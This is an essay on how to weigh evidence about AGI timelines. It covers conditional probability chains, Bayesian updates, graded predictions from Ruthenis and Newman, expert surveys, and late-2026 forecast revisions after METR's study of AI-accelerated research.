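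Alexander expects a new paradigm to catch up quickly because companies already have the chips. He thinks most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. His argument is plausible for a method that can use the same text and hardware. It is less convincing for a method that needs years of robot experience, or for a continual learner that has to spend months in a job before anyone can tell whether it works.

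His main point holds, because needing a new paradigm isn't a good reason to think AGI is decades away. But the 25% chance within three years depends almost entirely on the choice of rule and starting date. Evidence about a particular approach should count for more, and AMI Labs, which has an incentive to sound optimistic, hasn't promised a date for even its first world model.

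## How to weigh the evidence without assuming the answer

Nobody has built AGI, so neither side can settle the argument by pointing to one, and it is easy to pick a conclusion first and look for evidence afterwards. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini suspects that most people do this, and recommends wide margins of error. That is good advice, but people also need to know which results should change their minds, and by how much.

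### How each side assumes its conclusion

It's fairer to define AGI by what a system can do and leave the method open. If AGI must learn by changing its own weights, critics can win the argument by definition, because a model with frozen weights isn't AGI whatever it can do. We still wouldn't know whether an LLM with excellent notes could do a job for a year.

Critics also assume the answer when they conclude that LLMs can't gain an ability because nobody has explained how they would. Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind lists continual learning, modelling the world and forming new concepts among the weaknesses of current models. Researchers disagree about whether existing architectures can overcome them, according to *Что будет после AGI* (2026). The weaknesses therefore don't prove that LLMs can't reach AGI.

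In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis argued that if LLMs had any seed of general agency, the crude agent software of early 2023 would have brought it out. He took the need for ever more elaborate training and harnesses as strong evidence that LLMs had none. This argument assumes that generality is either present from the start or absent. By this reasoning, almost any improvement that developers had to work for counts as evidence against LLMs.

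Supporters make a similar mistake when they respond to every failure by naming something new to scale. When pretraining disappoints, they can point to reinforcement learning, then to inference, then to agents. Naming the next thing is fine if they do it in advance. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) rightly takes credit for having called agents "the next stage of scaling" in March 2025. But if he would have named something else had agents failed, their success is only weak evidence for scaling in general.

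One commenter on *A Bear Case* complained that the observations Ruthenis said would change his mind amounted to LLMs already being AGI. Another replied that this was hard to avoid, because people had wrongly thought that easier tests, such as chess, required general intelligence. Both have a point, and a critic can address both by naming a result that would raise their probability of AGI from, say, 10% to 20%, rather than one that would prove it.

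The burden of proof should fall on whoever is more confident, though both sides like to claim it falls on the other. Someone who gives scaling a 95% chance needs good evidence about every step, and someone who gives it 1% needs a good reason to think today's limits will last. Saying "I don't know" requires much less evidence, but it doesn't justify putting the chance at 50%.

### Can anyone know before trying?

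Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, thinks nobody can be confident either way until someone has scaled LLMs to about 10^29 FLOP, roughly 200 times the compute used to train Grok 4. He can't rule out that this would automate research by producing a clumsy system that keeps retraining itself for new tasks and is barely good enough to invent a better architecture within another year or two.

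We can partly test Nesov's view by checking how confident forecasts have turned out so far. Those about chips, spending and loss have often been right, but those about ability have a much worse record. The Effective Altruism Forum author who gave AGI by 2032 less than one chance in a thousand did so partly on the grounds that LLMs had never had a correct new idea. On the other side, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled predictions had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger collects the loudest predictions, so it's hardly a fair sample, but the record fits Nesov's view.

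Someone can agree with all of his view and still put the chance of success at 20% or at 80%. Each larger model also gives some evidence about the next, so we can learn something before the experiment ends. But the experiment has no agreed end. If 10^29 FLOP isn't enough, a supporter can ask for 10^30. If it is enough, a critic can argue that a system that keeps retraining itself is no longer just a scaled LLM. For a proper test, the two sides would have to agree on the compute, the permitted additions and a date.

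### Multiplying the steps

A probability for the whole plan is easier to discuss if we split it into steps. Suppose the claim is that scaling with additions will produce AGI, at the level of a median skilled adult, by 2035. These numbers are only for illustration:

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| The resources arrive | 80% |
| Loss keeps falling | 90% |
| Ability follows | 60% |
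| That ability is enough for AGI | 40% |

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.17

So the plan has about a 17% chance of success. Being certain about the resources would raise this only to 22%. The last number matters far more, since setting it to 10% gives a total of 4% and setting it to 80% gives 35%. Arguments about power stations are therefore mostly about a step that affects the total less.

The last step has the least evidence. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had been using METR's time horizons to forecast when AI could replace a leading company's software engineers. They acknowledged it was unclear what horizon this would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. If forecasters can't say what level of ability is enough for coding, there is little basis for being very sure about AGI.

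The calculation works only if each number assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. People often estimate each step separately, which can give a badly wrong answer when the steps are correlated. Suppose it's equally likely that neural networks are a very good route to intelligence, in which case each of four steps has a 90% chance, or a poor one, in which case each has a 50% chance. Each step considered alone then has a 70% chance. Multiplying four of those gives 24%, but the correct answer is the average of the two cases:

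(0.9⁴ + 0.5⁴) / 2 ≈ 0.36

The difference arises because each success makes the favourable case more likely. After three successes, the fourth step has an 84% chance of succeeding, not 70%.

Other routes raise the total further. Suppose that when the main chain fails, there is a 25% chance that scaled LLMs automate enough research to find what was missing. The total becomes 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.25, or about 38%. Only routes that depend on scaled LLMs should count. The possibility that AMI Labs invents AGI without them raises the chance of AGI but not the credibility of scaling.

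Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists many stages that must all succeed, gives each a modest probability, and multiplies them into a tiny number. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. He calculated that even at 50% each, Trump had only about a 2% chance, but Trump won. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start. People are also reluctant to give a step 98% even when that is the right estimate, and ten steps at a cautious 90% each multiply to 35%.

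Supporters can make the opposite mistake by listing many routes. Five independent routes with a 20% chance each would give a 67% chance that at least one works. But if all five need a solution to lasting memory, they may succeed or fail together, and the combined chance could be close to 20%.

### A worked update

Bayes' rule gives a way of updating on a result that the two sides expected to different degrees. In odds form it is

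new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if A is true / chance of the result if B is true)

Let A be the claim that scaling with additions will reach AGI by 2035, and B the claim that it won't. Someone who gives A a 25% chance puts the odds of A against B at 1 to 3.

AI's success on famous open problems in mathematics is the result to update on. Ruthenis expected that longer reasoning wouldn't solve mathematics. According to Todd, Gary Marcus called Eric Schmidt's 2025 forecast of such progress "pure fantasy". Todd thought AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Suppose the chance was 7% if A is true and 1% if B is true. The odds of A then go from 1:3 to 7:3, which is a probability of 70%. The result can be strong evidence even though both sides thought it unlikely, because only the ratio of the two chances matters.

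The 1% estimate is the weakest part of this calculation. A different critic might have expected LLMs to do very well wherever software can check the answers and to stall elsewhere. If that critic gave the result a 4% chance, the ratio is only 1.75 and the new probability is 37%. The mathematical results count against the view that LLMs could never make discoveries much more than they count against the view that mathematics is a special case.

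Failures are evidence too. Suppose A gave a 50% chance that somebody would solve lasting memory by the end of 2026, and B gave 20%. Nobody has, and the chance of that was 50% under A and 80% under B, so we multiply the odds of A by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The 70% falls to 59% and the 37% to 27%, which is almost where it started.

Related successes shouldn't each count in full. Multiplying by 7 for each of three mathematical announcements would take the odds from 1:3 to 343:3, or 99%. But once AI had solved one famous problem, everyone should have found the next much less surprising.

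Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gives an example of this in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant models reaching an eight-hour METR horizon by August. They didn't, although the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but not dramatically so. This was a sensible reading of the evidence he had, even though progress sped up in 2026.

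### Grading the bear case

*A Bear Case* is unusually good to grade because Ruthenis made many specific predictions and admitted that he might be wrong.

| Prediction, March 2025 | Result by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 | A gain of 12.4 points on Epoch AI's index, compared with 11.4 | Wrong, but OpenAI didn't build the much larger model he meant |
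| FrontierMath probably beaten by the end of 2025 | About 40% then, 94% by September 2026 | Too early |
| Longer reasoning won't solve mathematics | Hundreds of open problems solved | Looks wrong, though "solve" is vague |
| Reports of AI innovating by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Many proofs that software has checked | Wrong in mathematics |
| Reinforcement learning won't extend far beyond easily checked tasks | Prose and research judgement lag behind coding | Mostly right so far |
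| LLMs will stay terrible at keeping to a goal through long, complex tasks | Horizons of at least 16 hours, but poor handling of failed research ideas | Mostly wrong for engineering |
| LLMs will be useful tools in the 2030s, not AGI | | Not due yet |

The sceptic expected faster progress on FrontierMath than happened, so its saturation isn't evidence against him. He thought models could beat difficult tests without becoming generally intelligent.

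Progress on open problems is much more damaging to Ruthenis's predictions. He wrote that if mathematics were solved, he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and that this might invalidate his other predictions. Mathematics isn't completely solved, and a person supplied the main idea for the Riemann proof, but progress has gone much further than he expected. By his own account, he should now be much less confident in his other predictions, though this doesn't show they are false.

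Ruthenis's claim about easily checked tasks has held up best. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that AI's success on tidy benchmarks exaggerates what it can do in real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, which show AI completing much shorter tasks in practice. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than it would have on METR's trend. If this continues, Ruthenis could still be right about AGI even if he is wrong about mathematics.

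Ruthenis also expected the other theories to lose most of their plausibility by the end of 2025. Instead, many forecasters moved further from his view in 2026.

### Grading Newman's indicators

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (January 2025), Steve Newman described the slowest and fastest paths to AGI he could defend and listed observations that would distinguish them. By AGI he meant AI that could cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. If the fast path was correct, he expected major progress on many indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

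| Sign of the fast path | By December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning keeps improving, perhaps to superhuman scores | Top tier of FrontierMath saturated | Met |
| The same methods work without clear right answers | Prose and research judgement still lag | Partly met |
| AI finds what it needs outside a chat window | Good in software, unreliable in general computer use | Partly met |
| Fewer silly mistakes and more resistance to trickery | Better reasoning scores, which don't measure resistance to trickery | Unclear |
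| People adopt agents widely for open-ended work | Heavy use inside AI companies | Partly met |
| People give AI longer and longer real tasks | True at OpenAI, often with human help | Partly met |
| AI adapts to a workplace as a new employee would | Still no lasting memory | Not met |
| A larger model brings a broad advance, preferably in 2025 | GPT-4.5 was modest, and base models improved in 2026 | Met late |
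| Spending on data centres keeps multiplying | Close to $1 trillion a year | Met |
| A breakthrough each year as important as reasoning, probably including continual learning | Promising experiments with memory | Not met |

AI has met three indicators, one of them late, and clearly missed two. By Newman's rule, it isn't on the fast path. The two misses are closely related, because a model that could keep learning would probably adapt to a workplace much better.

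Newman's slow scenario doesn't fit well either. In it, AI makes a limited difference to mathematicians, and reasoning models struggle with problems that take people more than a few hours. Progress in mathematics and code has been faster than that, while progress in learning on the job has been slower than in the fast scenario. Newman allowed for this kind of mixture, noting that superhuman speed and knowledge might compensate for one or two weaknesses. But he didn't say which ones, so we can't tell from his list whether memory is among them.

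He thought the most important sign would be how much AI was speeding up AI research, but doubted outsiders would be able to see it. Outsiders have since seen some of it, which led several forecasters to revise their dates.

### What surveys of experts can show

Critics of scaling often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. AAAI published it in March 2025 with a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

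This is good evidence that most AI researchers in that group didn't believe in pure scaling. It's weaker evidence about the other two claims. Respondents could have disagreed about whether "current AI approaches" included reinforcement learning, tools or added memory. Someone who expected scaled LLMs to help invent a new architecture could also have answered "very unlikely". The answers are at least 21 months old, so they came before GPT-5 and all the major mathematical results.

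In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. But Sarma and colleagues note that the framing of a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the apparent change of opinion between the two surveys.

Todd reports that in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers answered a later AI Impacts question about when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem. Their median forecast was about 2054. If the Riemann proof counts, that was about 28 years too late. An error that large is a good reason not to treat 2047 as reliable, but we can't infer from it how much to move the date for AGI, because experts can underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still be right about everything else.

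The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gives a median date of 2050 for its experts and 2047 for its superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. These dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median respondent gave an 80% chance. The experts therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly half of 80%, or 40%. The dates are for when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after somebody builds it.

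The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has changed its mind surprisingly little. Asked how important AI will be, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their 2025 answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that. But the share of experts whose most likely answer was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute judged that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

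Earlier reporting on the same panel shows how easily a survey can be misread. The institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. But a panelist who answered 23% could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose a scenario, or could see a 23% chance that everyone will. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes the problem, and the institute corrected its wording.

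Forecasts on prediction sites have moved much more than the panel's. Sarma and colleagues report that the forecast time until AGI on Metaculus, where anyone can take part, fell from about 50 years to about five. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that people who forecast AGI there tend to be unusually interested in AI. An AI could also meet Metaculus's definition of AGI without being able to do most remote jobs.

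In Todd's scorecard of 18 months of forecasts, the public and superforecasters underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached that in April. The AI Forecast Ledger's record of failed predictions seems to contradict this because it tracks the boldest claims, while Todd mostly graded forecasts of benchmarks and revenue. Todd also says most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

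### The revisions of November 2026

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November, according to Inc. Russia. His odds rose from 1:1 to about 1.9:1, so he treated the new evidence as a little less than twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't. This moderate update is similar to that of someone who thinks mathematics is partly a special case. Legg knows the technology very well, but he also works for a company that is trying to build AGI.

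Other forecasters revised their forecasts much more after METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR see internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that progress was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

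Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give it up. Lifland's median had been around 2030. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had already brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

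Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains that people who changed their minds this much should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described similar acceleration. He is right in principle, because someone who fully expected METR to find a twofold speed-up shouldn't have changed their mind much when it did. But outsiders had good reason to discount the companies' claims about themselves, so independent confirmation gave them some new evidence. Even Greenblatt, who follows this closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

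METR's estimate also has weaknesses. Anthropic redacted much of the report, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would most need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Naam's data on shorter real-world tasks come mainly from OpenAI and Google, so the two sets of evidence could both be accurate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's researchers have since found AI's research abilities harder to measure as they improve.

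A twofold speed-up also doesn't distinguish Newman's scenarios very well. In his slow scenario, AI doubles the speed of the researchers looking for new breakthroughs, and there is still no AGI by 2035. Lifland and colleagues expect the speed-up to keep growing. If METR repeats the study in late 2027, a fivefold speed-up would strongly favour their forecast, while another twofold speed-up would favour Newman's slow scenario.
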